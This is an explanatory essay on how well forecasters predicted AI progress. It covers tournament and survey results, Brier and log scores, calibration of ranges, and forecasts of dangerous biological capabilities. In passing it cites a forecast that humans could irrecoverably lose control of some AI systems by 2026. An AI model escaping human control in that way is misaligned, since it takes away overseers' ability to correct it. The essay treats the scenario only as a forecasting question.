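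## Superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared forecasts from superforecasters and experts on the risks in question. Metaculus's record can't settle whether people who know AI forecast it better than people who are good at forecasting, because anyone can join and answer whichever questions they like. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had top records in earlier forecasting tournaments (usually on geopolitics), and 89 experts. The 172 questions ranged from events two years away to human extinction by 2100.

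According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then in a team of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in a team that combined the two groups. The institute promised prizes for accuracy on the 2024 and 2030 questions once those years had passed. It also rewarded persuasive arguments and good predictions of what other participants would forecast.

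The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reported that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little danger of an embarrassing result. Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations, such as slow comment threads and replies that took more than a week. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

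Superforecasters and experts could not persuade each other, but they could also be compared on the short-run questions. If one group forecast clearly better on these questions, which have known answers, that might be a reason to trust it on the rest.

### Four AI outcomes

In September 2025 the institute published a report on the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. They covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes:

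| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

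Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the average probabilities make the forecasts look worse than they were. For a test score, the probability is presumably the chance a forecaster gave to a result at least as high as the one that occurred, so even a calibrated forecaster's probabilities would average only 50%. On this reading, the three test scores fell at about the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of the experts' forecasts, which is somewhat high but unremarkable, and at about the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles of the superforecasters' forecasts.

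Part of the experts' lead may have come from following the news. Jacob Steinhardt, whose own benchmark forecasts did well in the same period, examined the tournament's forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). In July 2022, around the time first-round forecasts were due, the model Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. The superforecasters' first-round forecasts gave only a 5% chance that the best score would exceed 55% in 2024. The experts did not make this mistake, and Steinhardt thinks they may have heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final round but stayed below the experts. One participant commented on Steinhardt's post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result months before the public did.

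Steinhardt also suspected that the experts' ranges were too narrow at the top. Their median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost the same as his, but their 95th percentile was 95%, compared with his 97.5%. A Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, resolved at 94.8%, just below the experts' 95th percentile. The institute's figure of 21.4% suggests a lower result on the tournament's own question, which may have had an earlier deadline or different rules.

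### The penalty for 2.3%

The Olympiad forecasts show how the two main scoring rules penalize a forecast that was nearly certain and wrong. Because AI reached gold level, a forecast that gave this probability p gets a Brier score of (1 − p)² and a log score of −ln p. The table treats each group's figure as a single forecast and adds two other forecasts for comparison.

| Probability given to the gold | Brier score | Log score |
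|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 8.6% (experts) | 0.835 | 2.45 |
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.955 | 3.77 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |

The superforecasters' penalty is 14% larger than the experts' on the Brier score and 54% larger on the log score. The Brier score can't go above 1, and the 2.3% forecast already put the penalty close to that limit. Lowering the forecast to 0.1% would have added only 0.04 to the Brier penalty but more than 3 points to the log penalty.

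However, forecasters who give lower probabilities also score slightly better each time an unlikely event fails to happen. Suppose the two groups had given the same pair of probabilities on other questions that all resolved "No". The superforecasters would have needed about 17 such questions to make up for their worse score on the Olympiad question under the Brier rule, and about 20 under the log rule. A forecaster who said 0.1% would have needed 22 under the Brier rule and 50 under the log rule. Over a long record, the choice of rule therefore makes little difference when comparing 2.3% with 8.6%, but a large difference when comparing 0.1% with 8.6%.

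### Why four outcomes are weak evidence

The four AI results don't establish that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, because the outcomes may have been correlated. Each result fell within the most surprising 20.1% of their forecasts. A calibrated group would see four results this surprising about once in 600 times (0.201⁴) if the outcomes were independent, but one time in five if they always moved together. For the experts, the corresponding chances are about one in 28 and nearly one in two.

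The truth lies between these two cases, probably closer to the second than a list of four questions suggests. All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved between 2022 and 2025, and two of them were about mathematics. If each pair of outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the four questions would provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

Another problem with the Olympiad question is that it asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it could resolve by 2025 only if AI won early. Had AI failed, the question would still be open and the forecasters' cautious forecasts would not have been scored. A fair check needs questions that resolve on a fixed date whatever happens, as the benchmark questions did. The 38 questions also included other indicators of AI progress, which the institute left out of its averages of 9.7% and 24.6%.

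The four outcomes are still useful because they fit a larger pattern. The Metaculus crowd also underestimated benchmark scores in the Open Philanthropy tournament, on different questions and partly in earlier years.

### A tie overall, and a loss to simple rules

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant.

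The experts could lead on AI and still only tie overall because AI was a small part of the test. If every question counts equally, a lead on four questions disappears when the other side has a lead about an eighth as large on the remaining 34. The superforecasters did come closer on the climate questions for which the institute gives medians:

| Quantity in 2024 | Outcome | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
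|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technologies, the experts more so. In these examples, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. A single accuracy score averages these two effects, so it shows neither.

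Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. They far outperformed a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that this median forecast beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

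The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules are hard to beat on such questions. In an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, now the institute's chief scientist, political experts forecasting one to five years ahead similarly had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, as *Long range subjective probability* (2016) recounts. They did little better in their own fields than experts from other fields did.

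Predicting no change is still not a sensible way to forecast AI. On the MATH benchmark, it would have meant predicting a best score of about 50%, the record in July 2022, but a model reached 69.6% within a year. The no-change rule's good overall result must have come from other questions. Trend extrapolation is a tougher comparison for AI forecasters, because someone who knows the field should be able to predict when a trend will change, and the tournament provides no evidence that its participants could.

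### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the results don't show that better forecasters were more or less worried about these risks.

This finding is about beliefs, and it leaves open whether good short-run forecasters are also better at judging distant risks. Nobody has the record of long-run outcomes needed to answer that. On shorter horizons, *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* examined two seasons of a geopolitical tournament and found that people with a record of high accuracy tended to stay accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* acknowledges that whether the same holds over decades is still an open problem.

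The test was also weak. Noise in a measure reduces its correlation with anything else, multiplying it by the square root of the share of the measure's variation that is real. If a quarter of the variation in participants' accuracy reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.15. With 169 people, the usual margin of error around zero is also about 0.15, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

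The choice of questions may matter more than the noise. One reader of the 2023 report pointed to its finding that the participants most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising degree on 45 shorter-run indicators. Karger and colleagues likewise found that strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. When two camps make much the same predictions for 2024, the results for that year can't show which camp is more accurate. A better test would use questions on which the camps disagree and which resolve within a few years. The tournament has one such question, which is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

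Forecasting a benchmark score is a different task from judging whether a more capable system would kill people, so the experts' greater accuracy about AI progress doesn't necessarily make their greater worry about its danger more credible. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

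The institute also measured how well participants predicted one another's forecasts, and is testing whether this skill is an early sign of reliability. The participants who were best at it gave lower estimates of every risk, but someone can predict other people's forecasts well and still be wrong about extinction.

In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds than in percentages. An employee of the institute told a reader that superforecasters and experts were probably less susceptible to this effect, but that the institute had not designed the tournament with it in mind.

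### LEAP, the successor panel

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and the institute plans to continue it through 2028. The surveys have covered science, jobs, data centers, security, robotics and the risks of AI. In the summer of 2026 they also covered AI's benefits, such as longer lives and faster economic growth.

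In one of its first questions, the panel described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and others rightly objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

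Suppose one panelist is sure that 23% of the votes will go to "rapid", while another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that no one will. Both could answer 23%, but only the second has given a probability of rapid progress. The second panelist's best answer also depends on how the institute grades the answers. It is 23% if the penalty is the squared error, but zero if the penalty is the absolute error. The institute corrected its wording. Another critic objected that even the "slow" description assumed a lot of progress, which may have pulled the answers upward, and rewording the report could not fix that.

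The panel had asked when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the institute's later summary made superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an obvious interest in the answer.

LEAP does not yet have a long scored record, but some of its forecasts can already be checked against results. In a survey open from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast was clearly too low,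 although the test was small. A reader noted that the set contained 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together solved three. Because the question counts the best score by any model, one lucky run can raise the answer.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the "time horizon" that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, would report by the end of the year. In this survey, the term meant the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update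 Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group, since their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2028, two years before the experts' median of 2030.

A forecast about regulation also nearly resolved. In May and June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) did not count the order because the company had already released the models, though many people would call it a restriction.

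In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematics problems. The median answer was 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts answered 81% or more, and a quarter answered 30% or less. If the question resolves "Yes", a 60% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.16 and a 30% forecast will get 0.49.

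LEAP's early results aren't enough to conclude that the panel underestimates AI, because the first questions to resolve will tend to be those on which AI moved quickly, however well calibrated the panel is. A record score can pass a forecast before the deadline, but it can't be shown to have fallen short until the deadline arrives. Similarly, a question about 2040 can resolve in 2026 only if the answer is "Yes". The forecasts for the end of 2026 will be a fairer test once all of those questions have resolved, including the ones on which AI moved slowly.

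## The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) write that they wanted to track some key markers of AI progress while people were arguing about whether it was hitting a wall. The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. They forecast scores on five benchmarks, changes in four of OpenAI's risk ratings, the revenue of three AI companies and public concern about technology. Every question had the same deadline, December 31, 2025, so forecasters could be wrong by expecting either too much progress by then or too little.

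### Who answered, and when

The organizers recruited mainly through X and a monthly newsletter, so most respondents probably followed AI closely already. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI trends, analyzed the results and found that 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction.

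Epoch AI thinks the survey's respondents were probably more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else, which was a good bias to have at the time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts of the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that experts had also underestimated it, and that those who had been too optimistic were mostly company leaders. If a bullish group forecasts well in a year of fast progress, the result may reflect skill or only the group's usual optimism.

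About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model whose reported scores far exceeded some existing records. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the record rose from 2% to 24%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people on the survey's leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after it. The later forecasts were generally more bullish and did better. The ranks the AI Futures Project gives for its own staff imply that only 8 of the top 41 forecasters had answered before o3, compared with a third of all forecasters.

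### The benchmark forecasts

| Benchmark | Record shown to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
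| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld, and 20 points too low on Cybench. It beat a forecast of no change on all five, but so would almost any forecast that expected rapid progress. The margin was smallest on SWE-bench Verified, where a forecast of no change from o3's 71.7% would have missed by 9 points. (Binksmith and colleagues did not accept o3's score as a record, because it had five attempts at each problem.) A forecast that extended the existing trend would be harder to beat, but FrontierMath was only weeks old and had no trend to extend.

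The FrontierMath forecast of 40% is less impressive than it looks, because it combined two groups whose medians were not close to that figure. Epoch AI found that the median before o3 was about 30 points too low and the median after it was about 10 points too high. The later respondents had also started from the 24% that OpenAI reported for o3 from its own testing. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark and supplied the final result, measured at most 18.7% for o3. Epoch AI's analyst also forecast too high, writing in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year.

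Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents wrote for Cybench and suggests two reasons why their forecasts were too low. Some respondents pointed to the test's difficulty and did not extrapolate the trend in its scores. Many also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because models that were good at hacking would draw scrutiny. The organizers also contributed to the error by telling respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the correct record, they would have forecast 72% and missed by 10 points instead of 20.

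The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified is harder to explain. Respondents argued that companies train their models to do well on the benchmark and that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI thinks they were broadly right and finds it puzzling that scores stopped near 80%, since models had collectively solved 87% of the problems in its own tests.

Some of the outcomes are uncertain. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and newer models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasts and the outcome refer to somewhat different tests. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error.

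Respondents' accuracy on benchmarks gives little reason to prefer earlier or later dates for human-level machines. The AI Futures Project notes that the median respondent expected such machines in 2030 and that the group was about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for that date. But respondents who expected them after 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly better than those who expected them sooner, and the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39). People can also agree about next year's scores while disagreeing about how much those scores matter.

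### What a median leaves out

A median is only the value that the outcome should exceed half the time, so it can't show whether the forecasters knew how uncertain they were. Suppose two people both gave the survey's medians for FrontierMath and Cybench, but one gave 80% ranges of 35 to 45 and 57 to 67, and the other gave 10 to 70 and 32 to 92. The interval score for an 80% range is its width plus 10 for every point by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The first person scores 10 on FrontierMath but 160 on Cybench, where the outcome was 15 points outside the range, for an average of 85. The second person does better, scoring 60 on both.

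The spread of the respondents' medians measures how much they disagreed, so it doesn't fill this gap. Respondents can give similar medians even when each of them is very unsure. Filling the gap requires each person's own distribution, which would show at what percentile each outcome fell, whether the same people were surprised repeatedly, and how wide their ranges were.

Some of this information exists, because respondents could add 80% ranges to their forecasts. Epoch AI counted how many of the ranges contained the outcome:

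| Question | Valid ranges | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Company revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected with perfect calibration. For revenue and public concern, the figure was 65%. Across all seven questions, it was 77%, so the forecasts were slightly overconfident overall.

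That is better evidence about calibration than the medians alone could provide, but it is weaker than 906 ranges would suggest because they cover only seven events. Everyone who forecast Cybench, for example, faced the same outcome. A different result for company revenue alone could have moved the total by several points. Fewer than 40% of the people who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may have been more careful than the rest. Epoch AI's table also omits the widths of the ranges, which are needed to judge sharpness.

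### OpenAI's risk levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for catastrophic risks, originally rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas. Survey respondents estimated the probability that OpenAI would report a higher rating, measured before any safeguards, by the end of 2025. The scores below treat each median as a single forecast.

| Area | Change | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
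|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | Not resolved | – | – |

The three resolved forecasts average 0.26 on the Brier score and 0.72 on the log score. Someone who said 50% each time would have done slightly better, with 0.25 and 0.69. Epoch AI credits the median forecaster with correctly expecting the rises in cybersecurity and autonomy, but those forecasts were cautious, at 60% and 65%, and improved the scores only a little. Three questions are too few to show that the group was badly calibrated. With correct probabilities, all three ratings would rise about 12% of the time if they moved independently, and up to 30% of the time if they moved together.

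Most of the respondents' error came from the weapons forecast. A model could reach High either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that a model would struggle with truly novel threats, and Epoch AI agrees. They also doubted that models could help novices much, but Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 seems to have met this second condition. Superforecasters and biologists made the same mistake about novices in a separate study.

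That question was nearly left unscored. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its framework with one that tracks biological and chemical capabilities, so in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to call the question ambiguous. They later resolved it as "Yes". Without it, the group's average Brier score would be 0.14, which would look fairly good.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in the same revision and said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools in political campaigns. OpenAI no longer rated persuasion after that, so the organizers left the question unresolved. A literal reading could resolve it as "No", because OpenAI had not reported a High rating by the deadline. That would give the 40% forecast a score of 0.16 and lower the average to 0.23, but it would reward forecasters for a policy change unrelated to how persuasive the models were. The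 other three questions have a milder form of this problem, since each depended on OpenAI's decision to assign and publish a rating as well as on what its models could do.

### Revenue and public concern

| Quantity | Value shown to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | Under 0.5% | 2% | 0.625% |

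Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this is much more than it earned over the year. Epoch AI considered whether respondents had confused the two. Of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly used annualized revenue, two clearly used the full year's and the rest were vague, so confusion probably explains little. The starting figure was a bigger problem because it was based on a report of OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the total was about $6.4 billion.

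Epoch AI attributes most of the error to the growth itself. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year when many respondents expected it to double or triple. The old figure that respondents saw may explain more of the error than Epoch AI suggests. The median forecast was 3.4 times that figure, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion is $21.8 billion, which would have reduced the error in dollars by about 40%.

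The median forecast for public concern was about three times too high. A few respondents forecast more than 5%, expecting job losses and safety worries to alarm the public. Epoch AI suspects that many others gave the question little thought and picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

### Ajeya Cotra's entry

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, finished third. She registered her answers on December 13, a week before o3 was announced, and was one of two people in the top ten who answered before the announcement. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. She had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She considered her forecasts of OpenAI's ratings fine and her forecast of public concern a little high.

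She had forecast revenue of about $17 billion. At first she thought she had misread the question, because the companies' total revenue for 2025 was close to that. Then she realized she had simply multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate. Applying her multiple to $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion, still too low but much closer.

For 2026, Cotra published 20th and 80th percentiles as well as medians, so readers can check whether her ranges contain the outcome about 60% of the time. She forecast revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies, with a range of $60 billion to $300 billion. For METR's time horizon, here the length of task a model completes half the time, she forecast 24 hours, with a range of 15 to about 40 hours. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes. In her first correction, published in Planned Obsolescence (2026) ten months before the deadline,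 she called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative.

She also chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave her view of where they stood:

| Field | About 80% | Status in August | About 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
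| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a text game or visual novel as good as named favorites | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a publishable research paper | Ambiguous |

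Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. That figure is her impression, and several of the grades are judgment calls. She used two AI models to help with the grading, and they disagreed about the birthday party. For the research paper, she thought AI had done the mathematics, but readers doubted that it could write up the results well enough. She also notes that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI too. If four of the first five tasks and one of the second five are done by the deadline, her probabilities will match the frequencies exactly, and her Brier score will be 0.16.

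Her forecasts of extreme events will be much harder to grade. She gave a 0.5% chance that humans would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, her Brier score on the question will be 0.000025, and someone who said 5% will score 0.0025. Both scores are nearly perfect, and one year without a catastrophe provides very little evidence about which forecaster was right.

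### Nicholas Carlini's 90% ranges

In the same week that the AI Digest survey opened, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini launched one that required respondents to state their uncertainty. Carlini (2024) posed about 30 questions in *You should forecast the future of AI*. Respondents answer half of them with a probability and the other half with a range that they are 90% sure will contain the answer.

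His reason was that he expected people to be overconfident. Many people he spoke with had very confident opinions about the future of AI, and he argued, without giving figures, that five years earlier they would have been equally confident and "completely wrong". He also complained that confident people tend to make claims that nothing could refute, such as that AI can never reason.

Ranges can reveal overconfidence before anyone knows the answers. Suppose ten people each give a range with 90% confidence, and four say 10 to 30 while six say 40 to 80. At most six of the ranges can contain the outcome, so at most 60% of the group can be right. That could be bad luck on one question, but if the ranges conflict like this on most questions, the group's average must fall below 90%. The conflict alone doesn't show which members are overconfident.

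Carlini planned to email respondents each January from 2026 to 2030 to tell them how their own predictions were holding up. Testing his suspicion about the whole group would require counting how many of all the respondents' ranges contained the answers, as Epoch AI did for the AI Digest survey.

### The 2026 edition

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and "uplift" (how much AI speeds up people's work). The survey closed on January 25, and its questions cover events through the end of the year. Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, copied some of the questions, and its prices give a rough idea of expectations.

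One question is how quickly METR's time horizon doubles. The organizers will take the models that set records over twelve months, fit a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons and calculate the doubling time from its slope. In March, traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave a 53% chance that it would be less than four months. One of them calculated that the answer would be 3.7 months if METR never published another measurement, so the market's central forecast was for little change in the doubling time. Another trader objected that doubling times had been shrinking and that it was thoughtless to expect them to stay the same. The method partly hides such a decrease, since high scores late in 2025 raise the start of the line and make later growth look slower.

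Respondents also forecast the share of Americans who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, minus the share who think the opposite, in YouGov's last poll of the year. The latest result when the survey was open was −11 points. In April, traders on Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* put the chance of a negative result at about 86%. Cotra's forecast for public opinion was +4 points, but she was extrapolating from a different poll, which had found slightly more optimists than pessimists, so both forecasts could turn out to be right.

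## Forecasts of when models would reach dangerous capabilities

Some forecasts give a date by which AI models will be able to do something dangerous, such as help a person make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers and governments can use these dates to plan safeguards, which take time to build and should be ready before the capability arrives. A date forecast often comes with an estimate of how much harm the capability would cause, a different kind of forecast that is much harder to grade.

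### When models would match expert virologists

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that 78% of the experts had doctorates and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

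SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about troubleshooting virology experiments. The institute asked when an AI model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the test. The median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. By April 2025, SecureBio and the institute had found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the best team, so the median forecast was more than five years too late.

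The true date may be earlier, and some respondents may have been forecasting an event that had already happened. TIME reported that SecureBio was testing models for this capability without the forecasters' knowledge, and OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024.

The institute's summary charts the respondents' median dates, most of them between 2030 and 2040, but not the range each person thought plausible. We therefore can't count how many ranges contained the outcome, April 2025, as we can for the AI Digest survey. Respondents with the same median may have given very different chances of an early arrival. Suppose that in January 2025 someone had a median of six years and thought the capability equally likely to arrive in any month, if it had not arrived already. That person would have given it about a 3.4% chance of arriving by late April, for a log score of 3.4. Someone with the same median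 who thought a breakthrough had to come first might have given it a 0.1% chance, for a log score of 6.9.

The institute asked about thirteen capability scenarios. If each had a 3.4% chance of coming true by late April and they were independent, at least one would do so about 36% of the time, so one early arrival is weak evidence that the respondents were badly calibrated. The institute thinks models had probably also reached a second capability, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. Under the same assumptions, at least two scenarios would come true only about 7% of the time, but these two may not have been independent, since one improvement in models could easily have produced both.

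*We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* points out that only 3% of the roughly 1,500 experts the institute invited completed the survey, which they had been told would take 5 to 15 hours. People willing to spend that long may be unusually worried about the subject. If so, their risk estimates would tend to be too high, but it's less clear why their dates would be too late.

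### The risk given the capability

The institute also asked for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Respondents first gave an unconditional estimate, then one that assumed models had reached some capability by early 2026.

| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
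| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two kinds of safeguard | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are restrictions on AI models, including protection against jailbreaking, and a requirement that synthetic DNA companies screen their customers and orders.

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If AI never enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, nobody can score the 1.25% or the 0.4%. The condition about the virology test did come true, so the 1.5% can be scored after 2028. But as with Cotra's 0.5% for a loss of control, one year without a catastrophe would reveal very little. It would take about 190 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favor an annual risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by ten to one.

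The claim that the capability multiplies the risk by five can never be resolved, because it compares the risk with and without the capability, and only one of those can be observed. The increase may not even reflect the effect of the capability itself, since respondents who imagined models matching virologists by early 2026 may have raised their estimates because they also imagined faster progress in everything else.

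Someone can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still understand what stops people from making weapons, so the late date doesn't show that the 1.5% was wrong. The mistake does affect the 0.3%, though. A person who says 0.3% overall and 1.5% given the capability can't consistently give the capability more than a 20% chance of arriving by early 2026, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the whole 0.3%. Group medians need not follow this rule exactly. Once the capability arrived, a consistent respondent would have to raise the overall figure to about 1.5%, unless other news had changed their mind.

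TIME reported that the institute planned to survey the same experts again to see whether they had raised their estimates. The closest check so far is the institute's survey of a different group, conducted after the virology result was public. That group's median forecast for a similar event in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. These forecasters may have started from a lower estimate, or may not have thought a test score justified a fivefold increase.

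### A trial in the laboratory

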